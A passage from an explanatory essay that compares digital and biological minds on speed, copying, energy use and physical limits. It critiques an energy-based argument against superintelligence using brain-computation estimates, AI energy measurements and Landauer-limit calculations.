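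The faster systems support the memory explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each one from an entire wafer of silicon and puts the memory next to the processors. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says larger models respond more slowly because they need more computation and move more data. The latest Cerebras chip has about 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, according to Stratechery. The model speeds up by much less, probably because other delays limit its speed once the parameters arrive quickly. Its layers still have to run in order, and a large model has to be spread over several chips because each holds only 44 gigabytes.

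Taalas went further and built the parameters into the HC1's circuits, so the chip does not have to fetch them. It is about ten times as fast as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). Its speed relative to human speech is within a factor of two of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. But the model it runs, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters, so it is far less capable than the other models in the table. A trillion-parameter model would need about 125 such chips at the same density, and passing results between them would take time.

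*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (Branwen, 2025) lists ten other ways to make models faster, including shorter chains of reasoning, merged layers, higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and parameters built into the chip, as Taalas has since done with the HC1. Branwen would not be surprised if all ten together cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to a hundredth of a second. This is a guess, but the HC1 makes it more believable.

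Words per second is only a rough measure of thinking speed. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach an answer that an expert sees at once, and much human thought never becomes words. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the brain thinks at about 10 tokens a second, which would make Claude Fable 5.1 only six times as fast. Zheng and Meister's estimate that people act at about 10 bits a second has a similar weakness. Meister says in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that their study measured mostly conscious activities.

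### Copying, editing and pooled learning

A trained network is a list of numbers, so a computer can copy it exactly in the time it takes to copy a large file. Nobody can read the strengths of all the synapses in a living brain or write them into another. Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, and that American parents spend more than $200,000 on the first 18 years. A second copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. The companies behind popular chatbots already serve their users with as many identical copies as their chips can run.

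Bostrom and Sotala also expect copies to cooperate unusually well because they share a goal. This is less certain, since two copies with the same parameters can behave very differently if they receive different instructions. For example, a developer can tell them to argue opposite sides of a debate.

Engineers can also change any parameter. They round parameters off to save memory, delete the ones that matter least, and train a finished model further on new material. A popular method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones that adjust the model for a particular task. The additions fit in a small file that works with any copy of the same model. Such files are close to the skill modules that Sotala imagined digital minds passing to one another.

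However, engineers can't always tell which parameters to change, because they understand only parts of how the numbers in a large network produce its abilities. They mostly improve a model by training it further and testing the result. Sotala foresaw this problem and wrote that several of the advantages on the list would shrink if minds turned out to be hard to understand. But copying makes trial and error practical, since a developer can try a thousand changes on a thousand copies and delete the ones that went wrong, which nobody could do with people.

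Copies of a network can also learn together. In training, a developer typically runs many copies and gives each one different text. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change, and the training program averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one also learns from the text the others processed. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand human lifetimes' worth of data. Developers can fit that much training into a few months largely because the copies process the data in parallel.

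Artificial networks lose much of their advantage in sharing what they learn once training ends. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising from time to time, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. But developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it, so a copy that works out how to fix one customer's software does not make the other copies better at it, unless it leaves them written notes or the developer later trains on the conversation. No physical law prevents continual pooling, but today's products mostly lack it.

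### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton has explained why brains cannot copy or pool what they know. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he contrasts ordinary digital computing with what he calls mortal computation. Ordinary computing separates software from hardware, so any chip of the right kind can run the same program with the same result, and the program can outlive every machine it has run on. A mortal system, such as a brain, learns to use the particular hardware it has, including its flaws. Its parameters would be of little use in any other hardware, and its knowledge is lost when that hardware fails.

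Mortal computation could use far less energy than digital computation. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. An analogue circuit can do this using very little energy. It represents each input as a voltage and each weight as a conductance, which is how easily a component lets current through. The current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the input by the weight, and currents that meet in a wire add together. A digital chip instead represents each number as a string of zeros and ones. Multiplying two eight-digit strings in the usual way takes about 64 one-digit operations, each of which switches several transistors.

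The drawback is that no two analogue components are exactly alike, and heat and age change them. A conductance of 3 on one chip might come out as 2.9 on the next. A network that trains on the first chip learns to compensate for that chip's errors, so its settings will not work as well on another. (Hinton adds that such hardware is unsuited to backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust each parameter, because that method requires an exact description of what the network computed.)

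Engineers design digital chips to drive every signal to one of two levels, so that small differences between components do not affect the answer. This uses extra energy every time a transistor switches, but it makes a network behave identically on every chip, so it can be copied to any of them. Pooling what the copies learn also requires this exactness, because a correction calculated on one copy has to suit all the others.

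Digital chips use still more energy because they keep the parameters in a separate memory. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip would use about 300 kilowatts just to read the parameters of a brain-sized network a hundred times a second from memory 3 centimetres away. A brain stores each synapse's strength in the synapse itself, so it only has to move the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer than the synapses. However, separate memory lets a digital chip load a different model whenever its owner wants one.

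Taalas builds a model's parameters into its HC1 chip, which saves the energy of fetching them. The company can still copy the model by manufacturing any number of identical chips, but apart from small add-on adapters, each chip can run only the model it was made with. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into hardware. Ordinary AI chips therefore use some of their energy to be able to load different models, and developers could save that energy once they had a model they wanted to keep for years.

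Mortal systems can still teach one another, though slowly. Hinton compares this to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the pace of a conversation as 10 bits a second. At that rate, passing on a trillion parameters of eight bits each would take about 25,000 years, whereas a data centre can send them to another machine in minutes. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a pupil does not need a copy of every connection in the teacher's brain.

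### Limits that machines share with brains

Machines cannot escape signal delay. In the discussion under Erdil's post, one participant considered a single chip with 10¹⁵ multiplying units, one for each parameter of a very large network. At the density of an H100, it would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three millionths of a second to travel one kilometre, so the parts of the chip could not stay synchronized at more than about 300,000 clock cycles a second. That is still 300 times the brain's fastest firing rate, but thousands of times slower than an ordinary chip. Another participant replied that engineers would divide the work among thousands of chips with their own clocks. Each chip could then run at full speed, but a result sent to a chip a kilometre away would take just as long to arrive.

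Wiring also limits large computers, as it does large brains. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that as a computer grows, the number of connections it needs rises faster than the number of processors, so communication increasingly holds it back.

Heat prevents engineers from solving these problems by packing everything closer together. By Cannell's figures, a brain-sized machine running a million times faster than a brain would give off 10 megawatts of heat. If it could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's. Liquid coolant removes heat much faster than radiation does, but no cooling system in use could remove 10 megawatts from something the size of a brain. Engineers would have to spread the machine out, which would lengthen its signal paths and slow it down.

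Heat also makes memory access harder to improve. A modern AI chip has to be thin and flat so that a large heatsink can cool it, and Cannell points out that this shape restricts its connections to outside memory. Halving the size of the chip's features fits four times as many transistors into the same area, but at best twice as many wires to outside memory. As features shrink, the chip's capacity for arithmetic therefore tends to grow faster than its ability to fetch data.

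## The argument that energy use rules out superintelligence

Artificial networks need electricity rather than food. Stiefel and Coggan use a single equation to argue that this need for energy rules out superintelligence on present-day chips.

### The equation

Their equation is

E = E(brain) × f × G × s

E is the power that a superintelligence would need. E(brain) is the power that one human brain uses, estimated at 12 watts. f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain to do the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed, and s is the required margin.

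Stiefel and Coggan set G at eight billion because people achieve far more together than alone. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often suppose that a superintelligence would compare to us as we compare to apes. Their value for f is 2.7 × 10¹³, so

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

That is about 2 percent of the Sun's total output. If the machine only has to beat one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. For comparison, they put the generating capacity of the United States in early 2022 at 1.2 × 10¹² watts.

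They liken their formula to the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of guesses to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and they invite readers to try other values. But they expect "any reasonable set of assumptions" to give an energy demand orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial country.

### Where the factor f comes from

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, which simulates mouse brain tissue in fine biological detail. In one simulation of ten million neurons, the supercomputer ran at about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to get through a single second of the tissue's activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up in four steps:

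1. A mouse brain has about 100 million neurons, ten times as many as the simulation, so simulating all of it would take 2.7 megawatts.
2. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. A real human brain uses 12 watts. They conclude that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient than the computer.
4. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue. They assume that keeping up would take 30,000 times the power, which raises the factor to 2.7 × 10¹³.

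The third step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, a quarter of the figure in the paper. With the correct number, f is about 6.8 × 10¹², the main estimate falls to 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts, and the estimate for beating one person falls to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. The last figure is still 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, so the error alone does not refute the argument.

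A more important point is that the brain's own power use has no effect on the answer. Stiefel and Coggan get f by dividing the simulation's power by 12 watts, and then multiply f by 12 watts. The two cancel, which leaves

E = (power needed to simulate one brain at full speed) × G × s

With the arithmetic corrected, the term in brackets is about 8 × 10¹³ watts, and it would be the same whether the brain ran on 1 watt or 1,000. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine as intelligent as a person would need as much power as a detailed simulation of a person's brain.

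Stiefel and Coggan concede that a machine that reproduced what the brain does, without its precise biology, might be a thousand times more efficient, but they say this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. That is true of their main estimate. In the single-person version, however, a thousandfold saving brings the demand down to 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, which is slightly below US generating capacity, or a fifth of that capacity once the slip is corrected. So by their own figures, the demand is not always orders of magnitude beyond a large country's supply.

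### Simulating a brain and doing what a brain does

Stiefel and Coggan compare a car with an ox to defend their premise that a machine would have to do as much computation as a brain. A car and an ox are built very differently, yet both do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

The comparison doesn't hold for computation. Physics fixes the work needed to move a load, but the number of operations needed for a task depends on the method. A program can sort a million names by comparing every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. It can produce the same list by sorting small groups and merging them, which takes about 20 million.

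Simulating a device in detail is usually a very inefficient way to do the device's job. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, which might take a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, tracking the state of thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude longer.

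Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at about 3 million clock ticks a second. In the 1990s, people played its games on PCs running at 25 million ticks a second, using emulators, which are programs that imitate a console. Those emulators tolerated small errors. They needed patches for some games and sometimes got pixels wrong, but the games were still recognisable. One programmer who tried to write an emulator that matched the console perfectly struggled to make it keep up on a PC running at 3 billion ticks a second, so perfect accuracy raised the required speed by a factor of about 120.

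Simulating the circuits themselves takes even more computation. A program that tracked every transistor in the 1972 arcade game Pong could not run at full speed on the fastest PC available in 2011. Measuring Pong's computing power by the computation needed to simulate its circuits would imply that the 1972 machine was more powerful than the 2011 PC.

The Blue Brain simulation resembles the transistor-level version of Pong. Its builders wanted to learn how brain tissue works, so they had good reason to include details that an engineer making a useful machine would leave out. The simulation's energy use reflects how much energy a digital computer needs to reproduce those details, and is very weak evidence of how much computation the brain's abilities require.

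Stiefel and Coggan could reply that nobody knows which details can be left out. A real neuron may do something complicated with its inputs, and a machine that replaced it with something much simpler might lose an important ability. This uncertainty is serious, and it is why the estimates below vary widely. But being unsure how much computation the brain does is no reason to assume it does as much as one particular simulation requires.

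They also make their premise hard to test. They say that success in limited domains, such as navigating mazes or writing text, is not evidence of human-like intelligence, and they refuse to consider "shortcuts" such as clever program code. This lets them dismiss almost any efficient system that performs well. Skill at chess, at least, can require far less computation than brains have available. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any human. Byrnes estimates that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano added that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

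### How much computation the brain does

The most thorough attempt to answer this question is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He used four methods, which Open Philanthropy's shorter summary lists with their ranges.

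The first, which Carlsmith trusts most, adds up the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that each receives a spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to calculate the effect of each one, the total is

10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He allows a similar amount of computation for working out when each neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each, the range is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range probably covers learning as well. Other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical signals, probably add little because they are slower, less precise or less common.

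His firing rates are lower than many other estimates, including the few spikes a second that Zheng and Meister give for the cortex. Using three spikes a second would triple the top of the range for synapses, a small change in an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude.

The second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up the program's computation to the whole brain. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses for the two unknowns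 extend the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith describes his guesses as "very made-up". Similar calculations for the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, give from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much one thinks the retina does.

The third method uses physics to set an upper bound. Ordinary computers erase information as they calculate, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ if its circuits multiplied numbers the way present ones do. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more than this, but he does not consider the bound conclusive, because the brain may not do anything resembling decimal arithmetic.

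The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated the brain's rate of communication and multiplied it by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight leading supercomputers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Christiano's looser comparison with the V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000, suggested 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

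Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 percent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, says the science is far from settled. He also warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than most to low figures.

These are estimates of what would be enough, and the true minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

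### Lower and higher estimates

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's first method and lowers several of its numbers. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second are better guesses, and that one FLOP is enough for each spike at a synapse. He would then cut the total by perhaps another factor of 100, because engineers who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. He does not justify the exact factor. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as "a very conservative upper bound", which is close to what one Nvidia RTX 4090, a chip for gaming PCs, can do. He is 75 percent confident that a single PC with that chip could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years refining the software.

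Byrnes's main worry is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and have to make up for it with more computing power. He has already revised one of his supporting estimates, the maximum amount of information an adult brain stores. He raised it from about 10 gigabytes to 100 after readers pointed him to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. He says his conclusion had enough margin to hold despite the change.

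One commenter under the post argues that imitating the brain on AI chips would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, but AI chips work best on complete tables of numbers, so most of the operations would be multiplications by zero. The commenter assumes ten zeros for every real synapse, which makes about 10¹⁵ entries, each updated a hundred times a second. The commenter also calculates that a network with 10¹⁴ synapses would need the memory bandwidth of about a hundred RTX 4090s. These are reasonable objections to running a copy of the brain's wiring on today's chips. They apply less to a network designed for the chips, because it does not need the brain's pattern of connections.

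The case for much higher figures rests on the complexity of single neurons, including the processing in their branches. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, their result could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or ten billion per neuron.

However, like a perfect Super Nintendo emulator, a network that predicts a neuron's firing as accurately as possible has to reproduce all of the neuron's behaviour, including any parts that make no difference to what the person thinks or does. Carlsmith points out that neurons are noisy and that many of them do overlapping work, so modelling each one separately may be excessive. He also notes that his first method might overestimate an ordinary computer's power if applied to the computer's parts. For these and other reasons,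 he finds the arguments for figures below his main range stronger than those for figures above it.

### Running the equation again

These estimates can replace the Blue Brain simulation in Stiefel and Coggan's equation. The power needed to match one brain is then

FLOP/s required ÷ FLOP/J of the chips

FLOP/J is the number of operations a chip performs for each joule of energy. Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, when it works with 16-digit binary numbers. It does twice as many with 8-digit ones. Nvidia's newer B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter of the H100's energy per operation, according to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), which puts it at around 10¹³ FLOP/J. With Carlsmith's central figure, one brain-equivalent therefore needs

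10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹³ = 100 W to 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 W

Exceeding one brain threefold takes 300 to 3,000 watts, between the power of a desktop computer and that of an electric kettle. Exceeding eight billion brains threefold takes 2.4 × 10¹² to 2.4 × 10¹³ watts, or 2 to 20 times the US generating capacity that Stiefel and Coggan use.

| Basis for one brain | Power to match one brain | Power to exceed one brain threefold | Power to exceed eight billion brains threefold, compared with US capacity |
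|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 6.5 trillion times |
| Stiefel and Coggan, arithmetic corrected | 8.1 × 10¹³ W | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.6 trillion times |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (complex neurons) | 100 MW to 1 GW | 300 MW to 3 GW | 2 million to 20 million times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 10 to 100 kW | 30 to 300 kW | 200 to 2,000 times |
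| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 100 to 1,000 W | 300 to 3,000 W | 2 to 20 times |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 10 to 100 W | 30 to 300 W | 0.2 to 2 times |

Most of the difference comes from the amount of computation. At full speed, a Blue Brain simulation of a human brain would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, or about 400 million times Carlsmith's central figure. The rest comes from the hardware's energy efficiency. The Blue Brain computer performed about 5 billion operations per joule, and recent AI chips perform roughly 200 to 2,000 times as many, though on less precise numbers.

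The single-brain version of the argument fails by a wide margin. Even if matching one brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably more than necessary, exceeding it threefold would take at most 3 gigawatts. A few large power stations could supply that, and it is about 0.25% of US generating capacity.

These results assume that chips run at their full rated speed, but in practice they often wait for data. The effect can be large. Cannell calculated that just fetching the parameters of a brain-sized network would take 300 kilowatts. But many copies of a network can share the energy used for fetching. In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that about a thousand brain-sized AIs could run together on about a thousand graphics chips, using roughly 1 kilowatt each. By his reckoning, each would use about a hundred times the power of a brain and ten times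 that of a whole human body.

Using more energy than a brain is not much of a disadvantage if electricity is cheap. Byrnes considers a machine that uses a thousand times as much power as a 20-watt brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage where he lives.

The value of s is also uncertain. Stiefel and Coggan assume that three times the intelligence takes three times the computation, but it could take far more. If it took a thousand times as much, a machine three times as intelligent as one person would need between 100 kilowatts and 1 megawatt at Carlsmith's central figure, which an ordinary data centre could easily supply.

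The version of the argument that compares AI with all of humanity still holds, but it is much weaker. No developer could obtain 2 to 20 times the generating capacity of the United States today. But the shortfall is no longer a factor of trillions, and making software or chips ten times more efficient would eliminate most or all of it. The shortfall would be much harder to close if matching each brain took 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

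This version also depends heavily on G. Stiefel and Coggan multiply by eight billion as though a machine had to redo the computation in every living brain. People use most of that computation to see, move and run their own lives, and very little of it advances science or technology. Even in research, many people solve the same problems separately. Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that the output of ten people working together is not simply ten times the output of one. (Whether an AI would have to outdo all of humanity to be dangerous is a separate question.)

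Both versions of the equation cover only the power needed to run a finished system. Training a network means running it many times, so a developer might be able to power a superintelligence but not be able to train one. Carlsmith gives the same caveat about his own figures, which don't cover how hard it would be to create the software.

### How much energy AI uses now

Researchers and companies have measured or estimated the energy existing models use for particular tasks, usually in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. In 2025 Google reported that its median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) cites both figures and an independent estimate of roughly 0.3 Wh from the research group Epoch AI. AI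 Energy Calculator's *Transparency · sources* cites a 2026 study by Oviedo and colleagues that found a median of 0.31 Wh for leading models, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

A chatbot uses about 0.3 Wh to write a 500-token answer, as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in just under a minute. The answer is about 375 words long and would take a person two and a half minutes to say aloud, so a chatbot that produced text at the speed of human speech would average about 7 watts, less than a brain. This comparison is biased in the chatbot's favor, because a person who is talking is also seeing, balancing and remembering. Still, if writing competent prose took as much computation as a detailed brain simulation, no company could produce such an answer with 0.3 Wh.

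Harder problems take more energy. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy graphics chips used while 86 downloadable models answered seven sets of test questions. One set came from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Models that scored above 80 percent on it used between 1.5 and 50 Wh for each correct answer. Google's measurements suggest that including the rest of the computer, idle machines and cooling brings the total to about 1.7 times what the chips use, which would make the range 2.6 to 85 Wh. Human contestants have three hours for 15 problems, so a 20-watt brain uses 4 Wh per problem, whether or not it finds the answer. The energy these models use per correct answer thus ranges from less than a contestant's brain uses per problem to about 20 times as much.

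Yang and Armour's results also count against the idea that equal ability requires equal computation. On the same type of chip, a Granite model with reasoning switched on averaged 77.6 points across the tests, while a Gemma model with reasoning switched off averaged 79.5 and used 27 times less energy. In models with both modes, switching reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. Reasoning produced the highest scores, but in each of the three size classes a model without reasoning scored within five points of the best using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

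AI agents use far more energy than chatbots because a single request can set off a long chain of work. An agent might read files, write a program, run it, examine the errors and try again, calling the language model at each step. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, argues that people who work this way should consider the energy of a whole session rather than that of a typical chat query. Couch put a median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 41 Wh.

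In The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reported a much higher figure for his own work. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 percent of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, with a plausible range of 70 to 330. That comes to about 150 Wh per prompt, 600 Wh for a median session and 3 kilowatt-hours a day. His sessions were longer than Couch's and often involved several agents at once, which explains much of the difference. The token counts are exact, but Anthropic does not publish its energy use per token, so Hausfather used other people's estimates.

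Two laboratory studies help explain why agents use so much energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) finds that a request from an agent takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, because the model has to process much more text. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) finds that a system running an agent's tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy for each token it wrote as a chip kept fully busy by many users, partly because its chip sat idle while the agent ran other programs. Such waste depends on how people organise the work, and a company serving thousands of agents can fill that idle time with other users' requests.

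This is one reason published figures disagree so much. Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, report that electricity use per task varies by more than two orders of magnitude between types of work. They also cite a finding by Oviedo and colleagues that public tests overstate the energy use of commercial services by a factor of 4 to 20, because the tests leave out the energy that companies save by serving many users at once. A review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), suggests measuring energy per successful task, because an attempt that uses little energy is not efficient if it fails.

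The figures are also changing quickly. Google says the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year, according to The Climate Brink. But people have responded to more efficient computation by using much more of it, so total energy consumption has kept rising.

The most useful figure for the dispute over superintelligence would be the energy an AI needs to do a day of skilled human work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* (2026) offers a rough model, based partly on what companies pay for analysts' tasks such as building financial models. It treats about 12 million tokens as equivalent to an eight-hour day, which costs about $17 at $1.40 per million tokens. The model assumes that 60 percent of this price goes on delivering the service, and that electricity makes up 12 percent of the delivery cost, or about $1.20. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that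 pays for 20 kilowatt-hours, an average of 2,500 watts over the eight hours.

Hausfather's figures give a much lower result. His agents used about 53 Wh per million tokens, so 12 million tokens would take 0.64 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 80 watts over eight hours. The two results differ by a factor of 30, mainly because the first is based on electricity use inferred from prices and the second on estimates of energy per token. The range between them includes the 100 to 1,000 watts calculated above for one brain-equivalent, although that calculation used an almost entirely different method. Both results apply to work that AI already does well, and harder work could take many more tokens. If it took ten times as many, a day's work would average between 800 watts and 25 kilowatts.

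## How close computer chips are to their physical limits

If chips became a hundred times more efficient, a machine that now needs 100 to 1,000 watts to match one brain would need 1 to 10 watts, less than the brain uses. Silicon chips will probably stop improving long before they reach the limit set by physics.

### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states before the reset, but it can be in only one afterwards. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the number of possible microscopic states of the cell and its surroundings shrink overall. Since the cell's share has halved, the number of states open to the surroundings has to at least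 double, which means they have to take in heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 degrees, a warm room, this comes to

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

One joule can pay for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

To turn this into a limit on FLOP/J, one has to estimate how many bits each operation erases. One estimate comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers (16 bits) and puts out one (8 bits), so it loses about 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. It also rounds the number of erasures per joule down to 3 × 10²⁰, which gives

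(3 × 10²⁰) ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J

Good AI chips manage about 10¹³ FLOP/J, so the limit is about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. (Carlsmith's upper bound for the brain, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts, is higher still because it corresponds to only one erasure per operation.)

### Why real chips need much more

A chip that used only the Landauer energy for each bit would make constant mistakes. To store a bit, a chip needs an energy barrier between the state that means 0 and the state that means 1, and random heat sometimes pushes the bit over the barrier. In the simplest model, the chance of this is e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If the barrier is n times the Landauer energy, the chance is 1 in 2ⁿ, so a barrier equal to the Landauer energy gives the bit a 1 in 2 chance of flipping.

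Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If each transistor had one chance to fail at every tick, the chip would make about 130,000 errors a second with energy barriers 50 times the Landauer limit, but only one error in nearly 300 years with barriers 100 times the limit. Reliable chips therefore need barriers one or two orders of magnitude above the limit, and conventional chips turn all of that energy into heat each time a transistor switches.

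Moving data takes even more energy. The table shows typical figures for current chips from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips. The figures are in femtojoules, or millionths of a billionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ | 50 million |
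| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80,000 fJ, more than 500 times the energy needed to do arithmetic with it. Using each fetched parameter for many users therefore saves a lot of energy.

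Making transistors smaller does not solve this problem. The energy a transistor uses falls with the square of its width. But a chip also has to charge a wire to send a signal along it, and the energy this takes per millimetre at a given voltage hardly depends on the wire's thickness. Ho and colleagues checked industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 and found no improvement in capacitance, the property of the wire that determines this energy. As transistors have shrunk, wires have accounted for a growing share of the energy chips use.

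### A limit for present chip technology

Ho and colleagues, who were at Epoch AI, estimated how efficient a conventional chip could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They considered 4-bit arithmetic, which uses the least energy of the number formats now used for AI. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically about a tenth of them switch at once, so they took 30 switches as the minimum. They allowed up to 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. They assumed that each switch uses between about 10 and 350 times the Landauer limit, and that the wires run at between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

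At the midpoint of every range, the transistors use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use about the same. The total is about 37,000 times the Landauer limit, whereas Forethought allows only ten times the limit for an operation on longer numbers. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. A circuit could approach Forethought's figure only if it erased almost no intermediate information and used almost no extra energy for reliability or wires.

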